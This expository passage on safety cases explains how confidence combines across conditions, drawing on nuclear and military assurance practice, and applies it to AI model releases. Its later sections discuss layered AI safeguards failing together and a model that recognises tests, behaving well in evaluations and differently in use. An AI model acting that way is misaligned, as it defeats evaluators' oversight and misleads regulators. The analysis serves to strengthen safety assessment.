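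That reply depends on the assessor adjusting her figures correctly. Their own formula provides a better reply. If the first subclaim had half the weight, its ten parts should share that half, with 5% each. The calculation is then (10 × 0.05 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.725, the same as before. The jump to 90.9% comes from giving all eleven subclaims equal weight, which implies that the doubtful one matters much less than it did. Graydon and Holloway note that, in the papers they studied, every example that assigned weights to hazards weighted them equally, although hazards are rarely equally likely or equally serious.

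Even with correct weights, the average hardly changes when a proof fails if the hazard it covers has a small weight. To catch this failure, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the logical check that comes before any calculation, since reviewers would not accept a subclaim with a score of 0.05.

The logical check removes the extreme case but not moderate doubts that add up. Reviewers may accept twenty subclaims at 0.9 each, for an average of 0.9. If the system needs all twenty and they are independent, the joint probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the check cannot distinguish claims reviewers accept with near certainty from those they accept with less confidence. They expect the confidence calculation to reveal the weaker claims, but an average would not reveal this problem because all twenty claims are equally weak.

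Graydon and Holloway also criticise methods that multiply. In one of their examples, a developer is sure that it has dealt with four of twenty hazards, has "very high confidence" about thirteen and "high confidence" about three. Cyra and Górski's rule for necessary and sufficient lists gives "very low confidence" that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway find this implausible, but overall confidence should be lower than confidence about any single hazard if all twenty conditions are necessary and the doubts are independent. Even with 95% confidence in each condition, the joint probability would be only 36%. A stakeholder who expected a better result may be assuming that the doubts overlap, for example because the same engineers dealt with every hazard. The joint probability could then be as high as 95%, but the assessor would have to justify the overlap.

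Their other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that this rule gives similarly low results when the evidence is slightly weak for many hazards and when it is almost worthless for one hazard but perfect for all the others. The developer needs slightly better evidence about many hazards in the first case and needs to investigate only one in the second. A reviewer who sees only the final figure cannot tell which problem the developer has.

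### Passing each condition and passing the whole

Lawyers call a similar problem the difficulty about conjunction. In a civil trial, the claimant usually must prove each element of the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the element is more likely true than not. Suppose a claimant must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each element has a probability of 0.7, both meet that standard. But if they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claimant's whole case is more likely false than true.

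The philosopher L. J. Cohen discussed this difficulty in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), which Graydon and Holloway cite as a criticism of probabilistic logics. Cohen concluded that courts do not measure proof by the ordinary rules of probability. He proposed a different measure, in which a combination of claims is as well supported as its weakest member. By that measure, the whole case in the example would be as strong as each element, and the claimant would win.

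Under the ordinary rules of probability, a combination of conditions can be no more probable than its least probable member, and it may be less probable. Confidence here means probability, so a regulator cannot adopt Cohen's measure and still read the result as the chance that the system is safe. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim and accepts each of its seven components at 95%. The 5% doubts can add up to 35%, so the regulator is guaranteed only 65% confidence in the whole claim. If the components were independent, the figure would be about 70%.

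The regulator can avoid the problem by limiting the total doubt instead. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the doubts in the seven components may add up to no more than 0.05. They don't have to be equal, so the regulator could allow 0.02 for the evidence about detection, where certainty is hardest to get, and 0.005 for each of the other six. If the estimates are right, confidence in the seven-day claim is then at least 95%, whether or not the components are independent. The developer also has to establish the rest of its safety case, so if the 95% target applies to the top-level claim, the doubts in these seven components must total less than 0.05.

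## Calculating confidence when several conditions support the same claim

When any one of several conditions is enough to establish a claim, adding another can raise the assessor's confidence. In the release example, her confidence was 0.8 in the filters and 0.6 in the monitoring, and she calculated a combined confidence of 0.92 by assuming that the two were independent. If the misuse that gets past the filters also tends to get past the monitoring, 0.92 is too high.

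### Concerns removed by each line of support

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the calculation with the aircraft program that engineers test and statically analyze to show that it has no unreachable code. They draw a rectangle that contains every concern about the claim. One shape inside it covers the concerns that testing removes, and another covers those that static analysis removes. If the rectangle has an area of 1, the area of each shape is the confidence that the method provides.

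To find the area that the two shapes cover together, the assessor adds their areas and subtracts the overlap, which she would otherwise count twice. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. If they are independent, static analysis removes 90% of the concerns that testing also removes, just as it removes 90% of all concerns. The overlap is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and confidence in the claim is

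0.95 + 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.995

A quicker way is to multiply the remaining doubts. Testing leaves 5% of the concerns, and static analysis leaves 10% of those, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Bloomfield and Rushby call this rule the "product of doubts", and it works for any number of independent lines of support.

If static analysis removes only concerns that testing has already removed, confidence stays at 95%. If the two overlap as little as possible, together they remove every concern and confidence is 100%. In general, the combined confidence is at least the confidence in the strongest line and at most the sum of the confidences in all the lines, capped at 1. The assessor's confidence that either the filters or the monitoring will work must therefore be between 0.8 and 1.

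Independence matters more when each line is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two lines with 49% confidence each. If the lines are independent, multiplying the doubts leaves 74% confidence, but without independence the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

The rule can also mislead an assessor who was fairly confident before she saw any evidence. Suppose the engineers' earlier programs rarely contained unreachable code, so she starts at 90%. If static analysis alone leaves her at 90%, it provided no evidence for the claim, and adding it to the tests should leave her at 95%. The rule would still multiply her doubts of 5% and 10% and give 99.5%, because it counts her initial confidence twice. If she had started at 50%, the rule would be nearly right, provided the two results are independent given whether the claim is true. Testing alone would have moved her to odds of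 19 to 1 and static analysis alone to 9 to 1, which multiply to 171 to 1, or 99.4%.

### Doubt about independence

The step from testing and static analysis to the claim has a side condition that the two are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the assessor has 90% confidence in this and multiply:

0.995 × 0.90 = 0.8955

They report 89.5% and conclude that diversity adds little when the side condition is doubtful. But testing alone gives 95%, so an assessor who took the 89.5% figure literally could raise her confidence by discarding the static analysis.

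Multiplying treats the claim as having no support at all if the side condition is false. That is reasonable for some side conditions. For example, if the engineers tested and analysed an old version of the program, neither result may say anything about the version that will fly. But if testing and static analysis merely overlap, the tests are as good as they were before. Suppose that a failure of independence means total overlap. The assessor then has a 90% chance of being in the first case and a 10% chance of being in the second:

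0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

Adding the static analysis lowers her doubt from 0.05 to 0.0095, instead of raising it to 0.1045. Total overlap is the worst case, so her confidence is at least 0.9905, provided that learning whether the two are independent would not change her confidence in either one.

Guiochet and colleagues' formula for alternative arguments gives the same result. It multiplies the confidence in each line of evidence by a factor for how well that line supports the claim, then combines the products. If confidence is 0.95 in testing and 0.9 in static analysis, and the factors are 1 and 0.9 respectively, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9905. Doubt about how well static analysis supports the claim therefore reduces only the confidence that static analysis adds.

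### The same figures under different rules

Bloomfield and Rushby compare their rules on three conditions, in which the assessor has confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the chain rule, they assume that her confidence is 0.89 in the second condition if the first is true, and 0.95 in the third if the first two are true. The weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the result means |
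|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | Lowest possible confidence that all three hold |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | Confidence that all three hold, if they are independent |
| Chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Confidence that all three hold, given the conditional figures |
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | Confidence in the claim if exactly one of three equally likely situations will arise |
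| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | The same, for situations that are not equally likely |
| Strongest leg | largest of the three | 0.9 | Lowest possible confidence that at least one holds |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 | Confidence that at least one holds, if they are independent |

Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average needs a correction. They print a result of 0.865, but their terms multiply 0.8 by 0.3 and 0.85 by 0.2, which would make it 0.86. The table swaps these two weights, which gives 0.865.

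Depending on the rule, doubt ranges from 0.003 to 0.45, a factor of 150. Most of this difference comes from whether the claim needs all three conditions or only one. If it needs all three, confidence must lie between 0.55 and 0.8, whether or not the conditions are independent. If any one is enough, confidence must lie between 0.9 and 1. The chance that all the conditions hold cannot exceed the confidence in the weakest, and the chance that at least one holds cannot be less than the confidence in the strongest. Such ranges therefore never overlap, though they can meet at a single value when every condition has the same confidence. An assessor who chooses the wrong reading cannot correct her mistake by being more careful about independence.

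The two averages fall between these ranges. They concern a third question, which situation will arise, so they are not a compromise for an assessor who can't decide between "all" and "any".

Once an assessor knows that any one condition is enough, the main problem is whether the conditions are independent. Her doubt in the claim could be 0.1 or 0.003 depending on what she assumes, and the difference might decide whether a regulator accepts it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions and investigating further if the results differ significantly. They also recommend, but do not develop, a separate theory for each combination of methods. For instance, engineers know that certain kinds of test find certain kinds of fault, and could work out which of the remaining faults a particular static analysis would find.

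### Legs that rest on assumptions

An argument leg is one of several separate lines of support for the same claim. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) asked how much confidence a second leg adds when each leg depends on assumptions that may be false.

The first example is a leg based on testing. The claim is that the software in a protection system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. If the software handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident in the claim, assuming that the test demands are independent and represent real use. If the engineers are only 99% confident in this assumption, and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 0.01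 to 0.02. More tests of the same kind would not reduce the half of this doubt that comes from the assumption.

A second leg can help with the second half if it rests on a different assumption. In another example, each of two testing legs gives 90% confidence when its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 90% chance of being true. One leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Bloomfield and Littlewood again make cautious assumptions: two valid legs are no better than one, and the claim is false if both assumptions are false. If *r* is the probability that both are false, confidence from the two legs is

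0.9 × (1 − *r*)

If the two assumptions always fail together, *r* is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%, so the second leg adds nothing. If *r* is 0.05, confidence rises to 85.5%, and if *r* is 0.01, as it would be for independent assumptions, it rises to 89.1%. Confidence cannot exceed 90% in this cautious calculation, because the second leg protects against a false assumption but not against weak evidence.

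Two different kinds of leg can give higher confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine the 81% testing leg with a mathematical proof that the software meets its formal specification. The proof is certain if the specification is right, which they consider 90% likely. If the assumptions of the two legs are independent, the doubts again multiply, giving 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019, so confidence is 98.1%.

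Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that real assumptions are independent. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real use, they might reasonably wonder whether they had also misunderstood the system when they wrote the specification. Even rival teams can share mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research which found that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light overestimated their accuracy for more than a century, despite checking one another's work.

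Engineers can try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together. But to avoid sharing an assumption between legs of the argument, they may have to assume less in each leg, and they would then need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

Evidence from one leg can also undermine another. If testing finds a kind of fault that a proof had ruled out, the proof is worthless. The testing leg may still hold, because one failure in a long enough test is consistent with the weaker claim that the software fails once in a thousand demands.

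### When a second leg lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied testing and verification with a Bayesian network. The claim is again that a system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. The network contains six uncertain facts:

- how often the system really fails
- whether the specification is correct
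- whether the test oracle is correct
- whether the system passes verification against the specification
- whether testing finds a failure
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

The specification links the two legs. If it is wrong, the system is likely to be less reliable, and the oracle may also be wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the cautious assumptions that verification against a wrong specification always succeeds and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. They also make the generous assumption that the test demands match real use perfectly. They then study the best case, where verification succeeds and testing reveals no failures.

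In one example, the assessor has 80% confidence in the specification and 80% in the oracle, but if either is wrong, the other has a 50% chance of being wrong too. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 in the claim, and testing alone leaves 0.074. Using both leaves 0.062, only a little less than testing alone. Multiplying the two separate doubts would give 0.009, about a seventh of the correct figure.

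In another example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045, but most of this reduction depends on a negative association between the specification and the oracle. Littlewood and Wright describe the association as positive, but in the probabilities they list, the oracle has a 71% chance of being correct if the specification is wrong and only a 38% chance if it is right. This is a strange thing to believe about an oracle that engineers derive from the specification. If the association is equally strong in the other direction and everything else stays the same, their formula gives a doubt of about 0.09 for the two legs together.

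Even 0.045 is about three times the product of the doubts, which is 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144. This is partly because the assessor in this example is already about 80% confident in the claim before seeing any evidence, and multiplying the doubts counts that initial confidence twice.

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good results make the assessor less confident. In one, 17,921 tests without a failure lower her confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. A perfect run that long could mean that the system is very reliable or that the oracle is missing failures. With the probabilities in this example, the run supports the second explanation more.

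A second leg can have the same effect even if it would have raised her confidence by itself:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.9627% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Adding the successful verification to the successful tests makes the assessor's doubt about 88 times larger. In this example, less than 1% of systems would pass verification against a correct specification, but every system would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.03% to nearly 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and a wrong oracle makes the tests worthless. Verification still helps when it is the only evidence, because it removes many other doubts about the system, but few of those doubts remain after 10,006 successful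 tests.

This does not contradict the rule that two legs together are at least as strong as the stronger one, because that rule applies when the assessor's confidence in each leg is fixed. Here, the evidence from the second leg lowers her confidence in the first.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that this will happen to real experts. They acknowledge that some of the probabilities look unrealistic, including the near certainty that the specification is correct. They also could not find a case in which testing lowers confidence after a successful verification, although in one example it raises confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%. Without the verification, testing raises confidence in that example from 59% to 71%.

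The lesson applies outside nuclear engineering. Suppose reviewers expect even a good model to miss some requests in a very hard test of its safeguards, but a developer's new model refuses every one. The reviewers then have reason to check the test before crediting the result. If the same software scored the developer's other tests, those results are also in doubt.

### Two legs for nuclear software

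Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to justify safety software with two specific legs of argument, described in its guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The first, "production excellence", shows that the supplier specified, designed, built and tested the system well. For the second, "independent confidence building", people independent of the supplier examine the finished system, preferably with different methods. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that the safety case for the Sizewell B power station already used a two-legged argument for the software in its main protection system.

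Each leg covers a weakness in the other. A good process can still produce a faulty program, so somebody has to examine the program itself. But testing provides only limited evidence. To have 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure. ONR regards one in 10,000 as the best figure that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. In a common position published by ONR, a group of nuclear regulators also rejects assessments based only on verifying and testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification, design and coding methods matters too.

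Each leg gives some support on its own, so as evidence the two are convergent, but the acceptance rule requires both. A stronger first leg may reduce what inspectors ask of the second, "but both legs need to be sound". An operator with excellent test results therefore still needs the evidence about production, and one with an excellent supplier still needs the independent examination.

ONR also tries to keep the legs separate. If the supplier's process has a weakness, the operator has to address it with "compensating activities", which do not count as independent confidence building. The operator may use the same general technique for both only if the two uses differ enough, for example by analysing the code with two different tools. Otherwise, one faulty tool could undermine both legs.

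The legs still affect each other when the independent examination finds many faults, because those faults are evidence that the production process was poor. Besides correcting them, the operator has to re-examine that process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. ONR thus treats bad results in one leg as a reason to doubt the other, as in Littlewood and Wright's model.

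How much evidence each leg needs depends on how important the system is. *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) describes the practice for off-the-shelf devices such as sensors with built-in processors. Inspectors initially expect the independent leg to include source code analysis for the two more important classes of device, but may not expect it for the lowest class. An operator using a low-integrity device may also be able to rely on a certificate from an independent test house, but must check what the certificate covers and the evidence behind it.

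ONR also advises its inspectors to be wary when an operator combines several modest claims for low-integrity computer systems into a large reduction in risk, because it is hard to tell whether the software in those systems would fail together. Together, such systems should normally get credit for preventing no more than about 90% of failures in a given sequence of events. If three systems each stopped 90% of failures, an operator using the product of doubts could claim 99.9%, but ONR's limit would normally allow only about 90%, the same as for one system.

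### Whether AI safeguards fail together

AI developers also combine safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this approach with searching for one extremely dependable safety technique. The paper favours several layers because no known technique is safe enough alone, but it also examines whether different techniques would fail for the same reasons. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent and 10% of the time if they always fail together.

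Layers can fail together even when nothing connects them, simply because some cases are harder than others. As *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed this for separately developed versions of the same software. Suppose half of all attempts at misuse are easy to recognise and half are hard, and that each of two filters misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each filter misses 10% overall. Even if the filters are independent within each group, the chance that both miss an attempt is

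0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² = 0.018

This is nearly twice the 1% that multiplying the doubts gives. An attacker who sends mostly hard cases raises the rate further. If every attempt is hard, about 3.6% get past both filters.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* studies this problem for checks on the actions of AI agents, comparing fixed rules with checks by language models. It notes that earlier researchers measured correlated errors between language models from different companies. A developer therefore cannot assume that two filters are independent just because they come from different suppliers.

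*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures whether defences against misuse fail on the same cases. Two of the defences read signals from inside the same model and learned from the same data, so they seemed the most likely pair to share a weakness. Their failures were the most correlated of any pair, but only slightly above the study's baseline. So a high correlation does not by itself show that two defences have the same internal flaw. The reason for the correlation may not matter for a safety case, though. If both defences miss the same attempts because those attempts are hard, the second defence still adds less confidence than multiplying their doubts together would suggest.

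The study also separates two questions that a developer could confuse: whether two defences are weak against the same kinds of misuse when researchers attack each separately, and whether the same request gets past both. The second question is more relevant to the safety case because someone who misuses a product sends one request through all its defences.

This evidence is still narrow. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, the closest earlier measurement covered seven layers of defence around a single model, but only in single exchanges and not with agents that take many steps. Results for filters also don't show whether a developer's training, tests and monitoring fail independently.

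A model's ability to recognise tests would be a different kind of common cause, because the model might behave well in every evaluation and differently in use. Suppose an assessor has 0.9 confidence in each of three evaluations, any of which would be enough to establish a claim. If the evaluations are independent, her doubt about the claim is 0.1³ = 0.001. But suppose 0.02 of the doubt in each evaluation comes from the possibility that the model recognises tests, which would make all three worthless. If the other reasons for failure are independent, two evaluations leave a doubt of about 0.027, and three leave about 0.0205. Adding more evaluations of this kind cannot reduce the doubt below 0.02.

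The developer can reduce this doubt only with evidence about the common cause or with safeguards that the cause does not affect. In the release example, a model that recognised tests could undermine the evidence that it gives attackers little help (C1) and the evidence for its refusals under C2. It would have less effect on the evidence that the servers protect the weights from outside thieves.

The structure of the argument determines how much such overlaps matter. The assessor's confidence in the release was 0.948 when she treated all four conditions as independent, leaving aside her doubt about the list of hazards. If monitoring catches only misuse that the filters would have stopped anyway, her confidence that something covers misuse through the product when C1 is false falls from 0.92 to 0.8, and her confidence in the whole argument falls to

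1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.916

Her doubt rises from 0.052 to 0.084. But the team has decided not to rely on C1, and without it the same overlap lowers her confidence from 0.828 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

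## Deciding what follows when a condition is not met

To decide whether a release may go ahead, somebody has to apply an acceptance rule to the confidence figure. A stricter rule stops more unsafe systems but also more safe ones.

Suppose a regulator has four independent tests of a single claim, that a system is safe. As with the four reviews in the earlier example, an unsafe system passes each test with probability 0.2 and all four with probability 0.0016. If a safe system passes each test with probability 0.9, it passes all four with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A regulator that requires only three passes also accepts systems that fail exactly one test, which can happen in four ways:

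Safe: 0.656 + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.948

Unsafe: 0.0016 + 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.027

The last column of the table assumes that 10% of unsafe systems pass every test because of a common cause, such as recognising tests and behaving well in them.

| Passes required | Safe systems rejected | Unsafe systems accepted | Unsafe systems accepted, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 34.4% | 0.16% | 10.1% |
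| At least three | 5.2% | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 0.4% | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

If the tests are independent, relaxing the rule from four passes to three lets through 17 times as many unsafe systems, but it cuts the rejection of safe systems from about one in three to one in twenty. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe systems are and how bad each mistake is. If 100 of every 1,000 systems are unsafe, the looser rule accepts about 262 more safe systems and 2.6 more unsafe ones. In that case, the strict rule is better only if accepting an unsafe system is more than about 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone attack a power grid, but probably not of one whose worst failure is a wrong restaurant booking.

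With the common cause, the all-four rule accepts 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016 = 10.1% of unsafe systems, over 60 times as many as the regulator would expect from independent tests. It still rejects some unsafe systems that the three-pass rule would accept. More tests with the same weakness would hardly help, but adding one test that the common cause does not affect, and that unsafe systems pass 20% of the time, would cut the figure to about 2%.

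The regulator can also use the test results to estimate the probability that a system is safe, instead of counting passes. A safe system is 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a given test, and an unsafe system is 8 times as likely as a safe one to fail it. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the odds of safety start at 9 to 1. Three passes and one failure raise the odds to 9 × 4.5³ ÷ 8, or about 103 to 1, which is a 99.0% probability of safety. With one pass and three failures, the probability is only 7%, but the "any one" rule would still accept the system because it requires only one pass.

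With a possible common cause, a system that passes three of the four tests is 99.1% likely to be safe, but one that passes all four is only 98.3% likely to be, because a failure rules out the common cause. The regulator could not make a rule that favors three passes over four, since developers would fail one test on purpose. But it has reason to check for a common cause before relying on a perfect score.

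### Not shown and shown false

In the release example, nobody has proved or disproved that the model gives attackers little help (C1), so the developer can remove C1 from its argument without treating it as false. The argument from the other three conditions gives the assessor 0.828 confidence, leaving aside her doubt about the list of hazards. If she still thinks C1 is 70% likely, her confidence in the claim itself is 0.948, because C1 may protect people even though the developer cannot prove it.

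Now suppose a later test shows that the model can break into a realistic company network without help. C1 is false, and the 0.948 figure no longer applies. Even 0.828 may be too high if the developer tested its filters and servers against less capable attackers. If the assessor lowers her confidence in the filters (C2) from 0.8 to 0.6 and in the protection of the weights (C4) from 0.9 to 0.8, her confidence in the claim is

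(1 − 0.4 × 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.672

A failed test does not always show that a condition is false. In a software testing example with invented probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a program that fails its tests still has a 59% chance of being correct. This is because nearly all programs in the example are correct, and a faulty oracle fails half of the correct ones. So the developer has reason to investigate a failure before concluding that the condition is false, as long as the developer does not release the system in the meantime.

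### How a failure spreads

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. As Rushby explains them, a rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the claim follows from its support. Suppose a developer argues for C1 on the grounds that its model failed a set of break-in exercises. A report that criminals used the model to break into a hospital's computers would rebut C1. Discovering that the exercises left out the methods criminals use would undercut the argument, though C1 might still be true.

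Later writers added undermining defeaters, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines as reasons evidence might be unreliable. An example is a grading script that recorded successful break-ins as failures. Rushby thinks these categories add little to a human review. They are more useful when a condition is not met, because only a rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, while the others remove support for it.

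In Assurance 2.0, if reviewers cannot judge a subclaim true, every claim above it, up to and including the top-level claim, becomes "false or unsupported". Usually these claims become unsupported, since a claim can be true even if one argument for it fails. To show that a claim is false, a reviewer has to give a separate reason to reject it or show that the failed subclaim was necessary.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the developer either to defeat each defeater or to accept it as a residual doubt. The developer might defeat the one about the grading script by showing that the error affected only practice runs. To accept a doubt as residual, the developer has to show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst that could follow, is below a threshold for concern. Minor doubts can still add up. An automated analysis that leaves ten possible faults for people to check by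 hand may be tolerable, but one that leaves a hundred may not be.

The failure of one condition can also weaken the support for others that rest on the same evidence. If the same grading script scored the tests of the model (C1) and of its filters (C2), an error in the script removes support for both. The only sufficient set left is then monitoring (C3) and protection of the weights (C4), with a confidence of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. But if the script was right and the model did complete the exercises, the tests of the filters still count, apart from the doubt about more capable attackers. So the developer needs to find out why C1 failed before deciding which other conditions it can rely on.

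Conditions that depend on the same team can also fail together. In the earlier example of a single team in charge of the filters, the monitoring and the servers, the assessor would raise her confidence in C3 from 0.6 to 0.7 if she learned that C2 was true. Her confidence in C2 is 0.8, so to be consistent she must lower her confidence in C3 to 0.2 if she learns that C2 is false (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). The link raises her confidence that both conditions hold, but it also makes the monitoring a poor substitute when the filters fail.

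The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) tells military projects to question the whole safety case when new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted. Depending on how much this weakens the case, they may need to get more evidence, take remedial action or withdraw the system from service.

### What the developer can do next

A developer whose argument has failed can repair the system, replace the evidence, narrow the claim or rely on another sufficient set. If none of these works, the regulator should refuse the release. (If the missing condition is a duty, the developer still owes it whatever the evidence shows.)

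When a condition is false, the obvious choice is to fix the fault. The developer might retrain its model so that it can no longer break into networks. The developer then has to show with new exercises that the fault is gone, because retraining may have changed the model's behavior only on the exercises that exposed the fault. It also has to show that retraining did no damage elsewhere. If retraining changed how the model refuses requests, for example, the old evidence for C2 would no longer apply to the model being released.

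If the condition may be true but the evidence for it is poor, the developer can look for better evidence, which has to address the particular doubt. Rushby gives the example of a well-tested program that, a reviewer objects, might fail only in runs much longer than the tests. The engineers could formally verify the program for runs of any length. They could use static analysis, which also covers long runs but detects only certain predefined errors. Or they could argue that the program repeats a cycle without accumulating any state, so it behaves the same way in long runs as in short ones.

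Repeating a failed test is a weaker way of replacing evidence, but a regulator can allow it within limits. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example requires all four passes but lets a developer retake each failed test once, with new and independent questions. An unsafe system's chance of passing a given test rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and its chance of passing all four becomes 0.36⁴, or 1.7%. This is about ten times the chance without retakes but still below the three-pass rule's 2.7%. The rule with retakes also rejects only 3.9% of safe systems, compared with 5.2% under the three-pass rule, because the retakes provide more evidence. But if retakes were unlimited, almost every unsafe system would eventually pass.

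The developer may be able to support a narrower claim with the evidence it already has. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated figure. A developer can usually be more confident in the weaker claim, but must show that it is enough for the decision. For example, a claim about a trial with twenty customers is of little use to a regulator assessing a model's public release, unless the developer agrees to release the model only to those customers.

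The Ministry of Defence allows a project with incomplete safety information to proceed under limits on how people use the equipment. Those responsible should consider how to tell users about the limits and enforce them, whether the limits create new hazards, and whether several limits could interact to make the equipment less safe. An AI developer that restricts its model to vetted customers faces the same questions, including how to prevent those customers from reselling their access.

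To rely on another sufficient set, the developer has to show that the remaining conditions imply the claim and that their side conditions hold. It also has to reassess its confidence in the remaining conditions after the failure, as the case of the shared team showed. Rushby warns that removing a premise breaks a deductive argument unless the premise was redundant, in which case the developer should have simplified the argument. A developer that wants two sufficient sets can present them as two arguments, so that reviewers can assess each separately.

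A regulator can refuse a release without showing that the system is dangerous, because the developer bears the burden of proof. The Ministry of Defence treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case and expects the report to identify the shortfalls. When a developer's subclaims are too weak to imply the safety claim or too poorly supported to believe, Rushby advises changing the system's design if the developer cannot build a better argument for it.

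### Rereading the list after a failure

Suppose the developer tells the public that the safety of its release depends on C1, C2, C3 and C4, and people trust it partly because it set four conditions. Then C1 fails, and the developer announces that the other three were always enough. If it would have done the same after any failure, it never required all four. In the testing example, a developer that promises four passes but settles for any one is using the weakest rule in the table.

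The new reading may still be correct. If C2, C3 and C4 imply the claim, they did so before C1 failed, even if nobody had said so. Similarly, three passes and a failure are equally good evidence of safety whether the developer had promised three passes or four, provided it reports all four results. Reviewers should therefore examine a late change of reading carefully, but not assume that it is wrong. They should treat the new reading as a new argument, with its own side conditions and its own search for defeaters, and keep the same threshold for confidence.

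Requiring a safety case to satisfy every condition gives no protection if its writers are determined to find every condition satisfied. In September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, exploded over Afghanistan, killing everyone on board. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident in *The Nimrod Review*, completed in 2009. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

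Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. In a summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and says that writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

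Thirty years of successful flying is some evidence of safety, but it cannot rule out a rare fault. If a fault has a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft somewhere in the fleet, the chance that it destroys none in 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The Nimrod safety case was supposed to find such faults, but it started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. A rule that every item on its list must hold would not have helped, because the safety case would have marked each item as satisfied and left hazards off the list.

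Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). Sixteen years after his report, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still describes the standard of practice as mixed.

A developer can state the sufficient sets of conditions in advance, which makes it harder to reinterpret the list after a failure. In the release example, the developer would write before the tests that the claim follows from C1 alone, from C2 and C4, or from C3 and C4, and explain why. Reviewers could then check each set before anyone knew which condition would fail, when they had less reason to favour a particular answer. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends that experts review and agree early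 on any assumptions that evidence cannot replace, instead of waiting until the safety case report is under review.

Stating the sets in advance has limits:

- A developer can choose lenient sets from the start, such as four sets with one condition each. Reviewers still have to check that each set implies the claim.
- The developer can leave the sets alone but change what counts as meeting a condition. If "little help to attackers" has no precise definition, the developer can decide after the tests that the help was little. The conditions therefore need stated pass marks as well.
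- All the sets may omit the same hazard or rest on the same faulty evidence.

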